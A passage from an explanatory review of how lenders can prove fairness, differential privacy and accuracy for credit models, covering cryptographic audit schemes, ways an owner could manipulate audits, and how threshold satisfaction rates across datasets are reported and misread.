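| Bell and colleagues | a different private training method | logistic regression | about 3 hours |

### How an owner can pass without meeting the requirement

The simplest way to cheat is to show the auditor one model and use another. Commitments prevent this only if someone also checks later decisions against the committed model, as in OATH. Proving every decision would be safer but is often too slow.

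An owner can also choose the test data. Franzese and colleagues point out that a proof of fair training is weak evidence if the owner can pick an easy dataset on which almost any model would look fair. OATH lets the owner choose the calibration data, but its later audit uses customers' real applications, which would expose a misleading choice.

A third method of manipulation works even when the auditor supplies the data, as long as the owner sees the data before committing to a model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) trained models that behaved well on the known audit sample and badly everywhere else. One had an accuracy of over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new cases from the same population. Others had a disparity close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 on new cases. The cryptographic proofs would still be valid, because the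 models did perform well on the audit sample. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable to this manipulation. FairProof and OATH were among the three that resisted it.

The owner should commit to the model before the auditor draws a fresh sample, and then prove the result on that sample. Luck and colleagues prove that this order is secure if the sample is large enough. If the sample has 10,000 new applicants and the model must reach a measured accuracy of 0.82, a model whose true accuracy is below 0.80 would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The auditor shouldn't reuse the sample if the owner has learned much about it.

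Segal and colleagues tried to make public test data safe to use by randomly altering it after the owner had fixed the model. They rotated and cropped images, blanked out parts of them and added noise. In their experiments, deliberately biased models still had larger disparities than fair ones, but the guarantee assumes, without proof, that this always happens. The method suits photographs better than loan applications, because a rotated face still belongs to the same person, while changing an applicant's income may change whether they are a good borrower.

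The lender's 2,000 held-out applicants are weak evidence for an outsider, because they come from the lender's own files and its developer could have seen them. An auditor could instead test the model on people who apply after the lender commits to it. The disparity check could then finish within months, but to check accuracy, the auditor would have to wait to see who repays or find outcomes that the lender has never seen.

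Fresh test data doesn't protect the privacy proof, because that proof is about the training records, which the owner chooses. Confidential-DPproof shows that training protected each record, but a person whose record appears several times has a weaker guarantee, like the borrower with three loans. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their records with personal digital keys, so that the owner could prove that no key appears twice. They leave to future work an efficient version and a proof that it stops other manipulations of the training data.

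### Joining the three proofs

None of these systems proves a disparity limit, a privacy budget and an accuracy floor for the same committed model. Each of the nine that Luck and colleagues reviewed certifies only one type of property. They do show how to combine accuracy and correct training in a single statement, and adding disparity is mathematically simple. If h is the model, T the fresh test data, S the training records and r the random numbers used in training, the lender would prove that

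disparity(h, T) ≤ a, accuracy(h, T) ≥ b and h = Train(S, r).

To allow for sampling error, the disparity limit a has to be below 0.05 and the accuracy limit b above 0.80. If disparity is measured on 24,000 applicants in the present proportions and accuracy on 2,000 known outcomes, a would be about 0.037 and b about 0.815.

It is harder to ensure that the three proofs concern the same model and cover everything in the requirement. If the lender uses separate systems for the proofs, it needs an extra proof that their commitments contain identical parameters. The systems store numbers differently, and rounding a model's parameters can change its decisions on borderline applicants. Converting between types of commitment also takes time. OATH has to do this for the customer records it checks, and the conversion is the slowest part of its audit for logistic regression.

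The lender must not choose the random numbers r by itself. Otherwise it could train with many values, keep the model it liked best and give a proof for only that run, although the whole search would have used more of the privacy budget than that run alone. Bell and colleagues' protocol runs during training, so the lender can't apply it to a model it has already trained.

Even a perfect proof of the final run doesn't cover the lender's earlier experiments with the same borrowers' records, and it can't show that there were none. The auditor could require the lender to choose its settings without using those private records, or to include the whole search for settings in the proof.

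The training procedure in the statement also has to include any correction for disparity. The method of Bell and colleagues doesn't enforce a disparity limit, so the lender would have to hope that the model met the limit or adjust the cut-offs afterwards. If that adjustment used private records, it would need its own privacy proof. The procedure must also actually be private. If the code divides by a batch size that depends on the data, proving that the lender ran that code would only confirm that the training had this flaw.

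For logistic regression, computing time is probably not the main obstacle. OATH took less than three minutes to prove the decisions and the disparity for the 45,222 people in the Adult dataset, and Bell and colleagues took about three hours to prove private training. A lender with a neural network has no comparably fast way to prove private training, and proving thousands of the network's decisions could take months.

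Until a combined system exists, the lender can let an independent auditor inspect its code and logs under a confidentiality agreement. The lender can also publish a commitment to the model before the auditor collects data on new applicants. The public would still have to trust the auditor about the privacy budget, but anyone able to check a later decision against the commitment could tell whether the lender had switched models.

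## Reporting how often the thresholds are met across datasets

A lender choosing a training method will want to know how often the method has worked before. Researchers often answer with a satisfaction rate, the share of cases in which a model met every threshold. The cases can be datasets, repeated runs or threshold settings, so a rate of 60% can mean three different things:

- The method met the thresholds on three of five datasets. This is evidence about whether it will work on new kinds of data.
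- The method met the thresholds in 60 of 100 runs on samples from one population. This shows how much depends on luck in the sample and in the training noise.
- The method met 600 of 1,000 combinations of thresholds. This depends mainly on how demanding the combinations were.

The difference affects whether it is worth running the method again after a model fails. If the method meets the thresholds in 60% of runs on the lender's data, a second run may well pass, though it uses more of the privacy budget. If the method always meets them on some datasets and never on others, a second run on the same data will fail too.

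### Five datasets at ε = 1

Sanchez and colleagues tested FAIRPLAI on five public datasets covering income (Adult), school results (Student Performance), HIV treatment (ACTG175), diabetes (CDC Diabetes) and criminal justice (COMPAS). They trained several standard model types, using one software library to reduce disparity and another to add privacy. For each dataset, they set a policy tuple with a disparity limit and an accuracy target, and required ε = 1.

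| Dataset | Disparity: limit | Achieved | Accuracy: target | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.82 | met |
| Student Performance | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.77 | missed on disparity |
| ACTG175 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.72 | met |
| CDC Diabetes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.76 | missed on both |
| COMPAS | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | met |
| Average | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.756 | 0.766 | – |

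The satisfaction rate is three out of five datasets. Sanchez and colleagues also report averages, but these are a poor substitute. Average accuracy is above the average target even though CDC Diabetes misses its own target, because Adult exceeds its target by enough to make up the difference. That surplus doesn't make the diabetes model more accurate. Average disparity is above the average limit, although most of the datasets met their limits.

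Five datasets are too few to estimate a general success rate. With three successes out of five, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Even five out of five would be compatible with a true rate of 48%. With 12 successes out of 20, the interval still runs from 36% to 81%. These intervals are also valid only if the datasets are a random sample of the problems a user might face, but researchers usually pick public, familiar datasets.

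Rounding makes the count less certain. ACTG175 and COMPAS are exactly at their disparity limits when rounded to two decimals, so their unrounded values could be as high as 0.034 and 0.054. Only Adult is certain to have met its limit, so the unrounded satisfaction rate could be from one in five to three in five.

Sampling error matters more. If two groups are the same size and the model predicts positive for half of each, the standard error of the disparity is 1/√n, where n is the total number of tested records. The table below applies this rough formula to common versions of the five datasets. It gives one standard error for testing on every record and another for testing on a fifth of them. Testing on every record is possible with cross-validation, which tests each part of the data on a model trained on the rest.

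| Dataset | Records | Standard error: all tested | A fifth tested | Achieved disparity minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.005 | 0.010 | −0.01 |
| Student Performance | 649 | 0.039 | 0.088 | +0.01 |
| ACTG175 | 2,139 | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0 |
| CDC Diabetes | 253,680 | 0.002 | 0.004 | +0.02 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0 |

Student Performance has too few students to distinguish a disparity of 0.06 from one of 0.05. The difference is at most about a quarter of a standard error, and it would be statistically significant only with roughly 27,000 tested students. CDC Diabetes clearly fails, because its disparity exceeds the limit by more than four standard errors even if only a fifth of the records were tested. Adult would pass the lender's kind of test if all its records were tested, but not if only a fifth were. ACTG175 and COMPAS can't pass such a test because their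 measured disparities equal the limit. The five results are therefore one likely pass, one clear failure and three undecided cases.

Sanchez and colleagues' results don't match their statement that failures came "only under the strictest thresholds". ACTG175 met the strictest disparity limit, 0.03, and Adult met the highest accuracy target. Both datasets that failed had a disparity limit of 0.05, as did two that passed. Sanchez and colleagues may have meant strict relative to what is achievable on each dataset. That would fit CDC Diabetes, where the accuracy target of 0.78 was above the 0.72 they report elsewhere for a model with no privacy or fairness limits.

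The FAIRPLAI paper also states that ordinary models often failed to meet the fairness and accuracy requirements together, but its results table gives no satisfaction rate for ordinary models, so a reader can't tell how much FAIRPLAI improved on them.

### Accuracy figures that conflict

The accuracies in this table are hard to reconcile with those Sanchez and colleagues report elsewhere in the same paper for private models with ε from 0.1 to 10 and for models that are both fair and private.

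| Dataset | No limits | Private | Fair and private | Table of results at ε = 1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Student Performance | 0.89 | at most 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ACTG175 | 0.82 | 0.50–0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| CDC Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

On Adult, the model that met the thresholds was 82% accurate. Private models reached at most 68% accuracy, even at ε = 10, and the fair and private model reached only 51%. If the fair and private column is correct, no dataset reached its accuracy target, so the satisfaction rate is zero.

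The figures may differ because the lower ones are averages over several types of model, while the table of results describes only the best type. The average could be 0.68 and the best result 0.82 if some other type did badly. Averaging would also explain how a fair and private model on Adult could score higher than the figure for models without limits.

It doesn't easily explain COMPAS, where private models were more accurate than models without limits, even at ε = 0.1. Adding noise rarely improves accuracy that much, so the two figures may come from different settings or prediction tasks. The tuned models of Demelius and colleagues predicted re-arrest with only 65% accuracy, so Sanchez and colleagues may have predicted something else in the same records, such as the official risk score. One set of figures may also contain a mistake. Their code is public, so rerunning it could settle the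 question. Until someone does, the lender shouldn't rely on the rate of three in five.

### Repeated runs on one dataset

Suppose the lender trains a model to have a disparity of at most 0.05 on the training data. A larger disparity usually allows more accuracy, so the trained model's disparity tends to be at the limit. The true disparity in the population is then about as likely to be above 0.05 as below it. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that the chance of meeting the limit in the population approaches one half as the sample grows.

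Their remedy is to train for a stricter limit, with a margin that depends on the sampling error. If g measures how far a model exceeds the limit, training has to satisfy

average of g on the training data + z · σ̂/√n ≤ 0,

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of g, n is the number of records and z depends on the promised probability of success. For 95%, z is 1.645. With 10,000 training applicants, split equally between two groups and with approval rates near 45%, the standard error is about 0.010. The lender would have to train for a disparity of about 0.034 to have a 95% chance of staying within 0.05.

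This condition is hard to optimize directly. Xue and colleagues instead require the model to meet the original limit under every slight reweighting of the training records, which has almost the same effect in large samples. To promise a higher probability of meeting the limit, they allow larger changes in the records' weights.

They tested the method on Adult with demographic parity limits from 0.01 to 0.05, training 100 models for each setting. Ordinary training met the limit about half the time. The versions designed for success rates of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% came close to those rates. The 95% version's error rate was about two percentage points higher than that of ordinary training. With a limit on false positive rates instead, the success rates varied more, which they attribute to the imbalance of outcomes and groups in Adult.

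To count successes, they treated the whole of Adult as the population. They drew each training sample from it at random, with replacement, and checked the finished model on the full dataset. This gives the exact disparity, so the count isn't affected by sampling error in the test. The success rate is still uncertain, since 95 successes in 100 runs give an exact confidence interval of about 89% to 98%. The results also apply only to new samples from the same population.

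These rates are for a disparity limit alone. The method doesn't guarantee privacy, and private training would add noise that the method's margin doesn't cover. Each extra limit also lowers the chance of meeting all of them, and each extra test makes a good model more likely to fail.

The promised 95% is how often training produces a model within the limit. The lender still needs its separate 5% limit on how often the final check passes a bad model.

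### Average violations are not success rates

An earlier method addresses a different cause of failure, overfitting. A flexible model can meet a limit in training by fitting the peculiarities of its training records, then break that limit on new people. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) split the training data in half. They use one half to determine the model's parameters and the other to determine how heavily training penalizes each broken limit. There are only a few penalty weights, so they are much harder to overfit than a whole model.

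The following results are averages over 100 runs. The violation is the largest amount by which the model exceeded any limit on test data, and a negative value means it met every limit.

| Dataset | Violation: all data together | Split in half | Error: all data together | Split in half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business records | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
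| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Splitting the data greatly reduced the average violation on three of the four datasets, but also lowered accuracy. On Adult and COMPAS, Cotter and colleagues used neural networks more complex than necessary to make overfitting visible.

These averages don't show how many of the 100 runs met the limits. The average violation would be zero if every run were exactly at the limit, but also if half the runs were 0.02 above it and half 0.02 below. When Xue and colleagues counted successes for this method on Adult, they found only a marginal improvement over ordinary training. This makes sense, because removing overfitting brings the typical model back to the limit, and a model trained to be exactly at the limit still fails about half the time.

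Confidence bands can mislead in the same way. Xue and Yu report more than most, giving 95% bands for their average error and disparity at each disparity limit and privacy budget, alongside results for models with only one of the two constraints or neither. But these bands show the uncertainty in the average, not how much individual runs vary. If disparity averages 0.048 over 200 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.007 between runs, the 95% band extends from 0.047 to 0.049. That is entirely below a limit of 0.05, yet about 39% of the runs exceed the limit. Anyone who has done 200 runs can count how many met the limit.

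### Thousands of threshold settings

Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan (2021), in *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection*, varied the thresholds and tried to meet several at once by leaving out some of the model's input features. Dropping the postcode, for example, may reduce a racial disparity. They compared 16 strategies for choosing features on 19 datasets with three types of model.

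Each scenario combined a dataset, a type of model and a randomly drawn set of limits. Every scenario had a time limit for the search and a minimum F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall), drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. Other limits, which applied only in some scenarios, included a maximum equal opportunity disparity between 0 and 0.2 and a privacy budget drawn from a distribution with a median of ε = 1. A strategy succeeded if the model met every limit on validation data and then on test data.

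A strategy's coverage is the share of scenarios in which it succeeded. In the main benchmark of 3,318 scenarios, using all the features had 21% coverage, and the best single strategy had 60%. A program that predicted which strategy would suit each scenario reached 70%, and running five strategies in parallel reached 94%.

These percentages leave out the scenarios that no strategy could satisfy, so an ideal choice of strategy scores 100%. The exclusion makes sense for comparing strategies, which was Neutatz and colleagues' aim, but a lender might misread 70% as its own chance of success. If 400 of 1,000 scenarios are impossible to satisfy and a strategy succeeds in 70% of the other 600, it succeeds in 42% overall.

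The effect is large on Adult. No strategy met a minimum F1 score above 0.63, and 74% of minimums drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1 are higher than that. The program that chose a strategy had a coverage of 89%, which corresponds to at most about 23% of all the scenarios drawn for this dataset.

Leaving out failures can also hide why they happened. In 14% of the scenarios where every strategy failed, an exhaustive search tried every combination of features within the time limit, so feature selection couldn't have met the thresholds. In the rest, the strategies may have missed a solution.

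The overall coverage is an average of 19 separate rates, which ranged from 30% to 100% for the program that chose a strategy. Some of the narrower results seem to rest on very few cases. In scenarios with a privacy limit, the best strategy had a coverage of 78%. Every figure in that comparison is a multiple of one ninth, so the 78% is probably seven successes in nine, with an exact interval of 40% to 97%. Reporting the counts would have made the small number of cases obvious.

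Neutatz and colleagues measured privacy only by the ε of the model's training, which leaves out the privacy lost through repeated training during the search for features. Unusually, they published their datasets and, for all 19, the test results of every solution on the frontier. Readers can therefore apply different thresholds from those in the paper.

### How a rate becomes too high

Small changes to the thresholds can greatly change a satisfaction rate. All five datasets in FAIRPLAI's table would pass if every disparity limit and accuracy target were looser by 0.02, and none would pass if every one were stricter by 0.02. If the lender's limits of 0.05 and 0.80 applied to every dataset, only Adult would pass.

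Choosing thresholds after seeing the results can easily raise the satisfaction rate, even unintentionally. In FAIRPLAI's table, every achieved accuracy is within 0.02 of its target. That could be a coincidence, or it could be because the framework shows stakeholders the frontier before they choose. Choosing this way is reasonable when someone needs a usable model, but it makes the satisfaction rate nearly meaningless, because people who have seen what is achievable will seldom ask for anything else. A researcher can avoid the problem by publishing the thresholds before training or by reporting the rate for a range of thresholds.

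Drawing thresholds at random removes the temptation to choose favorable ones, but how often they are met then depends on the range they are drawn from. If Neutatz and colleagues had drawn minimum F1 scores between 0.5 and 0.6, far more scenarios on the Adult dataset could have been satisfied.

Some thresholds are so easy that a constant classifier, such as the program that approved every applicant, can meet them. In the public versions of ACTG175 and CDC Diabetes, the more common outcome makes up about 76% and 86% of the records. Unless Sanchez and colleagues rebalanced the data or predicted another outcome, a program that always predicted the more common outcome would have met every threshold on both datasets, including the accuracy targets of 0.70 and 0.78. The trained model failed to do so on CDC Diabetes. A report should therefore include the satisfaction rate of the best constant prediction.

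Reusing popular datasets weakens the evidence in less obvious ways. Sanchez et al., Cotter et al. and Neutatz et al. all used both Adult and COMPAS, and Xue et al. and Xue and Yu used Adult. Researchers have had years to learn which methods and settings work on these datasets, so the test portions are no longer truly held out. Ten papers reporting success on Adult are also much weaker evidence than successes on ten different datasets.

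Satisfaction rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same records, features, outcome and groups, and papers that name the same dataset don't always do so. Neutatz and colleagues used 5,278 COMPAS records, while Cotter and colleagues used 6,136. On Adult, Xue and Yu predicted income from only age, type of employer and education, with a separate rule for each sex. For a lender, a method's success on a few recent credit datasets that its developers had never seen would be better evidence than another result on Adult.

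If a method can refuse to return a model, its refusals need to be counted separately. Suppose a method refuses in 60 of 100 runs, returns 38 good models and returns two bad ones. It succeeds in 38% of runs, but 95% of the models it returns are good. A lender that needs a model soon will care about the first rate, and one worried about releasing a bad model will care about the second. Counting refusals as successes would give a success rate of 98%.

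### A model table

The table below shows what a full report for one dataset could contain. In this invented example, a researcher tests a private training method 100 times on public loan records, with a new random split and new training noise each time. Each run uses 20,000 records for training and 40,000 for testing, and the test records include 32,000 from group A and 8,000 from group B. The table uses one-sided 95% bounds, as in the lender's check.

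| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data and outcome | 60,000 loan records; repaid or defaulted |
| Thresholds | demographic parity disparity at most 0.05; accuracy at least 0.80; ε at most 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶ |
| When the thresholds were set | published before the first run |
| Disparity, first run | measured 0.031; upper bound 0.041; margin 0.009 |
| Accuracy, first run | measured 0.821; lower bound 0.818; margin 0.018 |
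| Worst returned model | disparity 0.061; accuracy 0.803 |
| Runs | 100 planned, 100 reported |
| Certified on every threshold | 71 |
| Not certified, but not shown to fail | 8 |
| Shown to break a threshold | 1 |
| No model returned | 20 |
| Satisfaction rate | 71% of runs (95% interval 61% to 80%); 89% of returned models |
| Privacy cost of one complete run | ε = 0.7 for training, 0.2 for choosing settings and 0.1 for adjusting cut-offs; total ε = 1.0 with δ = 10⁻⁶ |
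| Protected unit | one borrower with all of that person's loans, added or removed |
| Best constant prediction | accuracy 0.78, disparity 0; fails on accuracy |
| Same method without privacy | certified in 93 of 100 runs |

The first run appears in detail because the researcher chose it in advance. Showing the best run instead would exaggerate the margins. The interval for the satisfaction rate applies to further runs on the same records, not to other datasets.

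A study of several datasets needs one such table for each dataset, including those on which the method failed. It should then report the overall result as a count, such as "certified in at least 90% of runs on four of twelve datasets", and should not average accuracy or disparity across datasets.

The researcher could do 100 runs because the loan records were already public. A lender that repeated the experiment on its own borrowers' records would have to count every run towards its privacy budget.
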